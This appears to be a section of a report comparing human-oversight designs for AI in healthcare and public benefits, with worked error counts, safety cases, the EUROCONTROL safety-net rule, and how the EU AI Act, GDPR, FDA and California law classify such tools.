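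An audit that looks for only one kind of error is especially likely to push people towards the opposite kind. The X-ray software could flag findings missing from a report but not findings a radiologist had reported wrongly. Radiologists who knew this would have a reason to mention every doubtful spot, and some patients would then have needless scans.

Rising agreement between staff and the model is therefore hard to interpret. A team can learn more from cases where later evidence proved the model wrong. If staff increasingly agree with the model in those cases too, they are probably imitating it.

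### Safeguards

People find it harder to anticipate flags if they do not receive a verdict after every case. A service can instead report patterns across groups of cases every few months. Patients with a missed tumour cannot wait that long, so the doctor treating them should hear of a confirmed miss at once. The radiologist who made it can discuss it later alongside other cases.

Someone should also review each flag before it counts as an error. At the NHS trust, two senior radiologists judged every flag without knowing who had written the report, and a third settled disagreements. Reviewers should be independent of the vendor, which has an interest in how many errors its product appears to find. New York hides the scores from reviewers, but this protects less than it seems to, because reviewers who know how the unit selects cases also know that each one ranked near the top. Mixing in some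 randomly chosen cases would solve this.

Random cases are also needed because reviewing flags alone cannot reveal what the model missed. In the Dutch study, nobody reviewed the 19,815 X-rays without a flag. If a radiologist had checked 500 of them and found no relevant misses, then by the rule of three the error rate could still have been as high as 0.6%, or about 119 misses among the unflagged X-rays. To show that there were fewer misses than the 35 the audit found, the radiologist would have had to check about 1,700 without finding any. At one minute each, this would take 28 hours, several times as long as reviewing all the flags.

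Managers should be especially careful about using audits to discipline staff. When fewer than one flag in a hundred is right, a radiologist's total number of flags is almost useless as a measure of skill. Even confirmed errors are a weak measure when they are rare. At the Dutch rate of 1.4 confirmed misses per 1,000 X-rays, a radiologist who reads 2,000 X-rays a year would average 2.8 misses. Among 30 equally skilled radiologists, about two would have six or more misses in a given year by chance alone.

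Audit results should be allowed to start an inquiry into someone's work but not to serve as evidence in it. A complete ban on using them would protect people who repeatedly make dangerous mistakes. In an inquiry, colleagues would judge a sample of the person's original cases, including unflagged ones, without seeing the model's output.

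## Comparing the designs against the safety objectives

The trials and field studies tested different models on different people, so their results cannot rank the designs. We can rank them by applying each one to the same invented cases. Suppose a service decides 10,000 cases a year, of which 100 need action. The table shows how many of those 100 a person and a model would each catch working separately.

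| | Model catches | Model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person catches | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Person misses | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The model finds slightly more of these cases than the person but raises more false alarms. Of the 9,900 cases that need no action, the model would act on 693 (7%) and the person on 495 (5%).

### The same cases under each design

People working alone miss 20 cases. Full automation misses 15, including the seven that a person would have caught.

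Next, suppose people see the model's result before they decide. They accept 70% of the cases that only the model catches, which gains 8.4 cases. But they drop 40% of their own catches when the model flags nothing, which loses 2.8. They therefore miss 20 − 8.4 + 2.8 = 14.4 cases.

The check before effect covers only decisions to take no action. At 70% uptake, people again catch 8.4 more cases, which leaves 11.6 missed. They lose none of the cases they had already caught, because the check doesn't cover those. A retrospective audit leaves all 20 cases missed at the time and flags 12 of them later, when it may be too late to help.

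The check raises the number of false alarms from 495 to 542. People correctly clear 9,405 cases, the model flags 5% of these (470), and people wrongly change their decision on a tenth of the flagged cases, which adds 47 false alarms.

The total for advice shown first depends on how well people recognise bad advice. If they accept only a tenth of the model's 470 additional false alarms and drop 40% of the false alarms that they alone would raise, the total falls to 433. If they instead accept 70% of the 470, as they do with correct advice, it rises to 715.

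| Design | Missed at the time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 20 | 495 |
| Full automation | 15 | 693 |
| Advice before the decision | 14.4 | 433 to 715 |
| Check before effect | 11.6 | 542 |
| Retrospective audit | 20 (12 flagged later) | 495 |

With these numbers, the check does better than full automation on both counts. But only 12 of its 482 flags are right, so people review about 57 flags and add 5.6 false alarms for each additional case they catch. Showing people the advice first could also prevent some of their own false alarms, which this check cannot do.

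### When the order changes

Let $M$ be the number of cases that only the model catches, $P$ the number that only the person catches and $N$ the number that neither catches. If $u$ is the share of the model's correct catches that people accept and $d$ the share of their own catches that they drop, the numbers of missed cases are

$$\text{full automation: } N + P$$

$$\text{advice first: } N + (1-u)M + dP$$

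$$\text{check: } N + (1-u)M$$

At the same uptake, the check never misses more cases than advice shown first does. It misses fewer than full automation if $(1-u)M < P$, that is, if people reject fewer correct flags than there are cases only they can catch. In the example, uptake has to exceed 5/12, or about 42%, for this to hold.

Uptake in real services has been both above and below that threshold. It was probably well above in the German PRAIM study, but Kenyan clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of AI Consult's red alerts. At 19.5%, the check in the example would leave 17.7 missed cases, more than full automation would. But full automation would raise about 150 more false alarms than the check, so it would be the better choice only if one miss did more harm than about 57 false alarms.

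People may also accept advice more readily when they see it first, since the veterinary radiologists who made their own judgment first rarely changed it. Advice shown first would match the check if people accepted about 93% of the model's correct catches, or if uptake of the check fell to 47% while acceptance of early advice stayed at 70%.

The overlap between human and model errors matters as much as uptake. In every row of the next table, the person catches 80 cases, the model catches 85 and uptake is 70%, and only the number of cases that both miss changes.

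| Cases both miss | Full automation | Advice first | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 15 | 14.4 | 11.6 |
| 13 | 15 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| 15 | 15 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

If the person and the model err independently, the expected number of shared misses is three (20% of 15%). With 15 shared misses, the person catches nothing that the model misses, so human review can only remove correct catches. The better design can therefore differ between two models with the same accuracy. A team can find out how many misses are shared by having people and the model decide the same past cases separately, if later outcomes reveal the cases both missed.

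### The designs against the five objectives

Counts of misses and false alarms are relevant mainly to the last of the five safety objectives. The other four concern what happens when something goes wrong.

| Objective | Full automation | Advice before the decision | Check before effect | Retrospective audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model error alone cannot cause harm | Fails: the output takes effect directly | Uncertain: people may follow wrong advice or drop a correct finding | Largely met: a false flag does nothing until someone accepts it | Met: the decision has already taken effect, and people choose any follow-up |
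| People notice errors in time | Fails unless people examine the output before harm occurs | Partly met: only if people examine the case for themselves | Partly met: the model catches some human errors, but shared misses stay hidden | Fails for fast harm; may succeed for slow harm |
| Switching the model off leaves a safe service | Fails once the staff have gone | Met while people keep the skill and time to decide alone | Met if staffing does not depend on the check | Met: no current decision depends on the audit |
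| An identified person can decide and answer | Fails: nobody decides the case | Met only if people have the evidence, time, skill and authority to disagree | Met if people had these for the first decision and have them again when a flag appears | Met if people had these for the original decision |
| Total harm is no greater than under existing practice | Depends on weights: 5 fewer misses, 198 more false alarms | Depends on weights: 5.6 fewer misses, between 62 fewer and 220 more false alarms | Likely if misses are serious: 8.4 fewer misses, 47 more false alarms | Likely: no immediate change, and some of the 12 flagged cases may still benefit |

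The retrospective audit meets the most objectives, but all 20 missed cases are still missed at the time of the decision. The objectives are conditions for acceptable use, so ranking the designs by how many they meet would favor whichever design did the least.

The entry for advice also covers a model that passes on only findings or a patient history, because omissions can mislead people too.

Each entry is provisional until a team has evidence from its own service. Some evidence that looks relevant doesn't support the claim.

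| Objective | Evidence that would support a pass | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A model error alone cannot cause harm | A test with planted errors, including cases where the model wrongly stays silent | The model's sensitivity and specificity |
| People notice errors in time | Prompt follow-up of a random sample of cases, including those without a flag | A low number of complaints |
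| Switching the model off leaves a safe service | Several ordinary working days with the model off and the usual caseload | A written plan for returning to manual work |
| An identified person can decide and answer | Records of first decisions, time per case and correct overrides | A signature on every case |
| Total harm is no greater than under existing practice | A randomised comparison that counts harm from misses and false alarms | More cases found, or better written notes |

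### How a safety case makes the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by such evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. England's National Health Service (NHS) requires one for health software, along with a hazard log and monitoring after launch. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, points out that the NHS wrote these standards for predictable software and that they do not specify how to document changes in a model's behaviour.

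Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. The main claim is at the top, a strategy divides it into narrower claims, and each branch should end in evidence such as a test result. In a common notation, a diamond marks a branch that still needs work.

Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, drew such a tree for the Paige Prostate Suite, based on its use at one of three NHS trusts. Pathologists there examine digital images of prostate tissue for cancer. The software classifies each slide as suspicious or not. On suspicious slides, it marks the most suspicious point, maps all the suspect tissue and estimates how aggressive the cancer is. Pathologists see these results only if they click a button.

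The same software can serve as a check or as advice. US regulators approved its cancer-detection module only for use after the pathologist has made a judgement. The British and European approvals also allow pathologists to consult it while reading, which is how the NHS trusts chose to use it. The result stays hidden until the pathologist clicks the button, but they can do so before forming an opinion.

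The team mapped the workflow and applied the same guidewords as in the sepsis study. They found eight hazards and rated each one by judgement, because they had no data on how often these events occurred.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software classes a slide with cancer as clear | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| It classes a healthy slide as suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
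| It recognises a slide with cancer but marks a healthy spot | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Its map leaves out part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Its map covers the tumour and some healthy tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Its map covers only healthy tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Its cancer grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Its result arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

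The hospital's own requirements created one cause of the first two hazards. The hospital removed patients' identities before sending slides to the software, so a result could come back attached to the wrong patient. Its IT staff created a unique link for each patient to prevent this. A regulator who examined only the software would have had no reason to look for this problem.

The main claim in the tree is that the hospital has sufficient controls for the risks of deploying the software. The team divided it into four claims, covering missed cancers, false alarms, partly wrong results and delays. They then divided these by cause into narrower claims, such as the claim that the unique link prevents mix-ups. All five claims at the bottom are marked with the diamond because their evidence was still to come from the wider evaluation and the hospital's safety staff. The tree therefore sets out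 what the hospital has to show, but does not yet establish that the software is safe to use.

Two of the ratings are open to challenge. One is the team's rating of a misplaced mark as negligible. In an earlier study, the software correctly classed a slide as suspicious but pointed to a healthy spot, and a pathologist who had correctly diagnosed cancer then changed the diagnosis to benign. The developers have since added the tissue map, which gives pathologists a second indication of where to look. Jia and colleagues accept that the rating would have to rise if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide.

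The team also rated a late result as negligible, because pathologists can report without the software. This holds only while the hospital employs enough pathologists to read every slide unaided, and the argument contains no claim about staffing.

The team rated how often the software would err but did not study how it changes pathologists' decisions. They write that clinicians are "highly effective at preventing harm from reaching patients", but the mammography experiment with planted errors gives reason to doubt this. Two of the seven authors had worked for Paige, which is another reason for someone independent to review the ratings.

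A safety case is most useful when it states how much its assumptions can change before the conclusion fails. For the invented check, suppose that a miss does as much harm as 20 false alarms and that reviewing flags adds no harm. The check then reduces total harm as long as uptake stays above about 20%. A critic who doubts the assumed uptake of 70% could measure uptake and compare it with that threshold.

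### The air-traffic rule on capacity

Air traffic control has an explicit rule for the staffing problem. Software called Short Term Conflict Alert warns controllers, up to two minutes ahead, if two aircraft may come closer than the minimum allowed distance. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air traffic organisation, calls this a safety net and advises that "its presence is ignored when calculating sector capacity". Sector capacity is the amount of traffic controllers can handle in one block of airspace. An air traffic service that follows the rule therefore allows only as much traffic as its controllers could manage without the alert.

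EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on Ground Based Safety Nets* (2010) sets out the policy behind the rule:

- Air traffic control must remain tolerably safe if the safety net fails.
- A safety net must never be the only protection against a hazard.
- Controllers must know at any moment whether it is working.
- Their training should cover risk compensation, the tendency to take less care when one feels protected.

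The policy does allow a service to count the safety net's contribution to preventing accidents when it measures how safe its operations have been, but not to use that contribution in advance as a reason to accept more traffic. The document is less clear about individual hazards. The policy accepts a safety net as part of a combination of protections, but parts of the explanatory text say it should not count as a protection at all. Neither document is binding by itself.

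The invented service shows what the rule prevents. Suppose managers use the check as a reason to give everyone more cases, and people then catch 10% fewer of the cases that need action, or 72 instead of 80. If the loss is spread evenly, the check recovers much of it, leaving 14.5 cases missed. That is fewer than the original 20, so the managers see an improvement. But whenever the model is down, the service misses 28 cases per 10,000.

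If people catch 29% fewer cases, the service misses 20 with the check, the same number as before the check was introduced, and 43 without it. The managers have then cancelled the check's entire safety benefit by raising the workload, and the service misses more than twice as many cases when the software fails as it did under the old routine.

A strict version of the rule would exclude designs meant to save work. EUROCONTROL avoids this by treating decision-support tools separately, because they may increase capacity and change how controllers work. The Swedish screening trial tested a model in that role, and its comparison with ordinary practice included the reduction in readings. A hospital that introduces a check as a safety measure and later cuts staff because of it has moved to a different design without making such a comparison.

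Some services already have too few staff to work safely at full volume without the model, so they need a plan for reducing the volume when it fails. Air traffic control can do this by increasing the distance between aircraft, and a screening programme could postpone routine appointments.

### When the model decides better than people

The strongest argument against fallback designs is that the human decision they protect may be less accurate than the system's. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* in October 2026, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. Like a panel of doctors, the system proposes diagnoses, considers cost when choosing the next question or test, and commits to an answer when it has enough evidence.

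On very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, and general physicians who could consult reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, adds that physicians without references solved 22% of the 304 hard cases. 박 also cites TechCrunch's criticism that hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or a team, so the comparison may exaggerate MAI-DxO's advantage over real practice.

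That criticism applies less to the emergency cases, and other research suggests the same. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which researchers gave an OpenAI reasoning model real cases from a Boston emergency department. They compared its diagnoses with doctors' at three points between triage and admission, and the model matched and often outperformed the doctors.

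Average accuracy is evidence about total harm. In 100 of the hard cases, MAI-DxO would be wrong 17 times and the physicians 64 times. For the system to do more harm through wrong diagnoses, its average error would have to be nearly four times as harmful as a physician's, or about 2.7 times as harmful in the emergency cases. Errors can differ this much in harm, since a missed heart attack matters far more than a mislabelled rash, but an argument that relies on such a difference needs evidence that it exists.

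However, an average cannot rule out a rare and dangerous kind of error. By the rule of three, an error that never occurred in the 304 cases could still have a true rate of about 1%. Because a journal selected the cases for their difficulty, they also provide little evidence of how the system would treat the many patients with nothing seriously wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. An accuracy figure also does not show whether anyone would notice the 17 errors in time, whether the hospital could manage without the system, or who would answer for the result.

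Still, the formulas for the invented cases show how strong the objection is when the gap is this wide. In 100 hard cases, the physicians could have been right where the system was wrong at most 17 times. Even with all 17, the system alone would be right 64 times, and a check would match full automation only if physicians accepted 73% of the system's correct suggestions when they were wrong themselves. If they were right where the system was wrong only five times, they would have to accept 90%.

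A check would still improve greatly on existing practice. With five such cases and an uptake of 50%, physicians would go from 36 correct diagnoses per 100 patients to 62, assuming they never gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. That is more than half of the possible gain, but 21 patients per 100 would receive a wrong diagnosis that full automation might have avoided.

Checking a design against the five objectives would not reveal this loss, because the last objective compares the design with existing practice rather than the best available alternative. A fallback design can meet all five and still cause more harm than full automation would. Its builders should therefore record the estimated loss beside the objectives. The loss comes from waiting for better evidence, and if it is as high as 21 patients in 100, it is a strong reason to start a controlled trial of a larger role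 for the model.

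## How laws and regulators treat these designs

The law sometimes treats a model more leniently when it is used only for auditing, but a model that advises people often remains under the same rules as one that decides. Some rules apply based on the role the developer describes on paper, and others based on the model's influence in practice.

### High-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or have it developed, from deployers, the organisations that use it. A system can be high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, or under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. These uses include assessing who qualifies for public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants.

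Under Article 6(3) of the official text (European Commission, *Article 6*), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if its provider intends it for at least one of four limited tasks.

| Exemption | Example |
|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year applied for |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Pointing out contradictions in a finished document |
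| (c) Detecting decision patterns or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Finding anomalies in a teacher's grading |
| (d) A task that prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions an official may need |

The reasoning behind all four exemptions is that the systems they cover do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider judges whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons before the system goes on sale or into use, and register the system in an EU database.

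The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission interprets these rules. They are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

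The draft interprets the exemptions from high-risk status narrowly. In the European Commission's view, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so a provider cannot avoid high-risk status just by requiring a person to make the final decision. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is limited. The draft illustrates this limit with examples from public benefits.

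| What the system does | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags applications for possible fraud, which a person then investigates | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports, which the case handler must also review | Exempt |
| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
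| Translates applications | Exempt |

The fraud example is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal, even though the system does not itself refuse anyone. A system that evaluates an individual case or recommends an outcome does more than prepare for a decision. Even labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task. A model that stops at an assessment, before the decision stage, is therefore usually still high-risk.

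The draft treats summaries more leniently than the evidence supports. A summary can steer a decision by leaving something out, as when g-AMIE omitted a patient's abdominal pain. The draft addresses this by assuming that the case handler will check the relevant information in the reports. If busy staff read only the summary, the system has much more influence on the decision without any change in its legal status.

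Providers also can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. If several modules together materially influence decisions about individuals, the draft treats them as one system, even if each module could qualify for an exemption by itself.

### The exemption for detecting decision patterns

Exemption (c) fits audit-only use best. It allows a more substantial role than the others, because the system's comparison can lead a person to change an earlier assessment. The European Commission sets three limits:

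1. A person must have completed the assessment, including every necessary step.
2. The system may only compare that assessment with earlier decisions or patterns. It must not infer criteria from earlier decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.
3. A person must properly review any discrepancy before it affects the assessment. The reviewer should consider the original evidence as well as the system's output, and the system should explain what differs instead of only raising a flag.

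In the draft's main example, a system analyses public officials' past eligibility checks to find patterns or deviations for quality assurance. It does not propose outcomes on live cases or evaluate staff performance. The Commission considers that such a system could qualify.

The second limit is hard to apply to machine learning. A model for comparing offices, for example, learns from past decisions which features of an application go with refusal. Using it to identify an office with unusually many refusals is arguably still comparison, but using it to advise an official that a particular refusal should have been an approval probably counts as proposing a new assessment. The draft does not discuss this case directly.

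A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or performance at work. Predicting how people will behave counts as profiling, though simply grouping them by age may not.

An audit can profile the applicants or the staff. In one of the draft's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's usual recruitment decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The comparison alone could qualify for exemption (c), but evaluating the recruiters disqualifies the system. A benefits audit that estimates each applicant's health or financial need could lose the exemption for the same reason. The Commission concludes that its example of past eligibility checks involves no profiling, but says little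 about how a system could find "similar cases" without evaluating the applicants. Comparing which documents staff requested, or which rule they cited, would be safer than modelling the applicants.

Qualifying for the exemption does not show that an audit is safe. Under the draft, some risks may remain, and no separate assessment of them is required once a condition is met.

### Why the exemptions do not reach medical devices

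Article 6(3) applies only to the uses listed in Annex III. It does not cover systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), however small their role.

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, simple Class I medical devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, are not high-risk under this rule. Software that looks for cancer in medical images generally needs an outside assessment. A safety net like the one in Vara MG would therefore be high-risk, although it only prompts radiologists to review decisions they have already made.

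When an AI system is a component of another product, its auditing role can be the reason it is classed as high-risk. The European Commission counts detecting dangerous situations and supervising another safety system as safety functions. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that lawmakers have since excluded systems used only for quality control unrelated to safety. But a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

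The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a proposal to exempt medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could restore some of those requirements later. Medical device law would still apply, so an auditing tool would not become unregulated.

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

A high-risk system must allow people to oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people in charge must be able to do:

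- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

These duties overlap with the practical conditions for real human control but mainly concern what the system enables people to do. Article 14 does not set a minimum time per case or a required rate of catching errors. Even if a provider supplies clear instructions and an override button, a deployer could still give staff so many cases that they have too little time to use them.

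The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act doesn't require this for most other high-risk systems, although a second independent judgement would also help in many of them.

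A system that qualifies under Article 6(3) is not subject to the Act's detailed human oversight requirements in Article 14. Exemption (c) still depends on proper human review, so the builders of an exempt audit have to design and test that review themselves.

### The new dates

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. For products under Article 6(1), the new date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and would take effect three days later. The amendments left the four exemptions unchanged but simplified registration for exempt systems.

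The legislators gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026. That standard covers providers' quality management, so builders still lack an official standard for designing human oversight.

### SCHUFA and decisions that rely heavily on a score

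EU data protection law already applies, and its rules depend more directly on how much a model influences a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

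In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this article to SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but it disclosed only the score and the general method, withholding the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

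The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A narrower reading would have left a gap in the law, because the bank made the formal decision but could not explain the score, while the agency could explain it but would have had no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

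Under the ruling, a person's signature on a decision does not establish who or what made it, and the supplier of a score can be responsible for the decision even if the supplier never deals with the applicant.

The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong or a test for measuring reliance. An organisation could use planted errors to gather evidence that its staff reach their own decisions.

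### The US exemption for decision-support software

US law takes some clinical software out of the definition of a medical device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a device that acquires signals.
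2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion excludes many audit tools, regardless of their role. Software that checks signed X-ray reports against the images analyses images, so it cannot use this exemption. A tool like AI Consult, which reads clinicians' notes, is more likely to qualify, but it would have to give clinicians enough information to judge its comments, which a green tick alone does not do.

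The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026. Under the revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. However, wrong advice tends to do more harm when it names a single action.

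The fourth criterion, that a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, comes close to requiring real human control. The FDA considers that professionals may not have time for this review in urgent situations. But the test mostly concerns the intended use and what the software shows, and it doesn't measure how often professionals actually review the reasons. Software that meets all four criteria may still lead many of its users into automation bias.

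### California's rule on refusing care

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

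The law does not forbid software from approving care, so it allows a form of one-directional authority. It covers simple programs as well as machine learning. The batch refusals that ProPublica reported at Cigna would be hard to reconcile with the law's requirement to consider each patient's history.

This rule regulates actual practice more closely than the FDA's test, because it prescribes what the clinician must consider. Insurers must also periodically review their tools' performance and outcomes and let regulators inspect the tools. But the law sets no minimum time for a clinician's review and does not require testing whether clinicians notice the software's errors. A clinician could open every file and still follow the software's suggestion nearly every time. To detect this, regulators would need time records or a comparison with independent judgements.

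### One tool under all four rules

Suppose an organisation pays for home nursing, and its staff decide who receives it. A tool meant to reduce wrongful refusals could report every few months on patterns in past refusals, flag an individual refusal before the letter goes out, or score each application before anyone decides. In the table, the organisation is a European public agency under the first two rules and an American health plan under the other two.

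| Rule | Report on past refusals | Check before the letter goes out | Score before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably exempt if it profiles nobody | Unclear | High-risk |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Not an automated decision if staff really made the original decisions | Probably not, if staff judge each case first | An automated decision if staff rely strongly on the score |
| FDA device rules | Probably not a device if it analyses only administrative decisions | Depends on whether it only checks coverage rules or advises on care | Depends on the same distinction |
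| California | Allowed, since it decides no current case | Allowed if a clinician makes the refusal and resolves the flag | Allowed only if a clinician makes an individual determination |

The check before the letter goes out is the hardest design to classify under the AI Act. Exemption (c) may cover it, because an official has already completed an assessment and the exemption allows a later change after proper human review. The draft guidelines' recruitment example also made a comparison before recruitment had finished, and it failed only because it profiled the recruiters. But the benefits example excludes proposing outcomes on live cases, and flagging a refusal comes close to proposing an approval. Exemption (b) is unlikely to help, because under the draft, an improvement should not change anyone's rights or economic position. Until the final guidelines settle the question, a cautious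 provider would treat this version as high-risk.

Somewhat perversely, a check that could correct a wrongful refusal in time may carry heavier duties than a report that comes too late for the applicant. There is still a reason for the difference, since the check influences individual cases and can mislead. If officials start to refuse doubtful applications quickly because they expect the tool to catch mistakes, the absence of a flag may in effect decide the outcome. The SCHUFA ruling did not concern missing flags, but an applicant could use its focus on actual reliance to argue this.

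Under the GDPR and the Californian law, the organisation needs evidence of how staff work, including their first decisions, the material they opened and what they did with each flag. Under the AI Act, classification depends mainly on the intended purpose, which the provider has to assess before anyone uses the product. The provider's own description is not conclusive, because the European Commission also considers sales materials, technical documents and foreseeable uses. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material promotes them. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

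The agency can also change a tool's intended purpose after buying it, for example by using a product sold for quarterly reports to score live applications. Under Article 25 of the Act, the agency can then take on the duties of the provider of a high-risk system, even though the model has not changed.

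## Running the design and deciding when to change it

An organisation can also drift into giving a tool a larger role without anyone deciding that it should. To notice the drift, it needs a record of how people decided cases before they could see the model's output. Silent running, in which the model processes live cases but nobody deciding them sees its results, can provide that record.

### Silent running

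Hospitals have sometimes put models into use without any independent test. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had adopted before outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not work out these rates because they saw one alert at a time.

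Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software for running silent trials in pathology. Three institutions used it to test a model that predicts from an ordinary tissue slide whether a tumour has a particular mutation. The software searches for new cases on a schedule, sends each slide to a fixed version of the model, and stores the score, the timing and any error. A team can then calculate how many eligible cases reached the model, how often it failed and how long the results took. For a fallback design, the team should also store each person's decision, the time it took and the eventual outcome.

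Testing on live data reveals problems that tests on past records miss. For example, past records might include a laboratory result that arrived only after the doctor had decided. In London, about two weeks of silent running showed that the threshold for Google's mammography model was out of date. An NHS project, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used the results of its silent phase to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety case.

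The right length for a silent run depends on what the team wants to learn. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a London children's hospital ran a model silently for six months and 1,052 admissions, and grouped the results by month. The model predicted length of stay, so the true answer was known as soon as each child went home. In the invented service with 10,000 cases a year, the check would raise about 40 flags a month, so a month or two would give a fair idea of the workload. But only 12 flags a year would be correct. If six correct flags appeared in six months, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 26 a year.

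Some of the unseen flags will point to real mistakes, so the team should decide before the silent run who will review them and how soon. This review also makes the silent run a retrospective audit.

Silent running cannot show how people will react to the output. According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, it cannot directly establish whether a model reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) likewise calls for a separate comparative study of benefits and unnecessary reviews. While testing AI Consult, Korom and colleagues found that when a clinician acknowledged a red alert, the software ran the model again on unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. A silent run could not have exposed this loop, because clinicians would have had no alerts to acknowledge.

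Silent trials are becoming common, but their methods vary. Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced CANAIRI, a collaboration that promotes local silent trials. According to the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*, the collaboration plans consensus standards and wants the trials to cover human factors too.

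### How a fallback turns into automation

A check before effect depends on a first judgement made without the model. Staff in a hurry may open the model's output first and then record a judgement that matches it. The team can detect this from the software's log if staff opened the result on their own screen, but not if a colleague told them what it was. The team can also check whether first judgements agree with the model more often than they did during silent running. If they do, the team can plant errors in the model's output to find out whether staff are copying it or getting better at the task.

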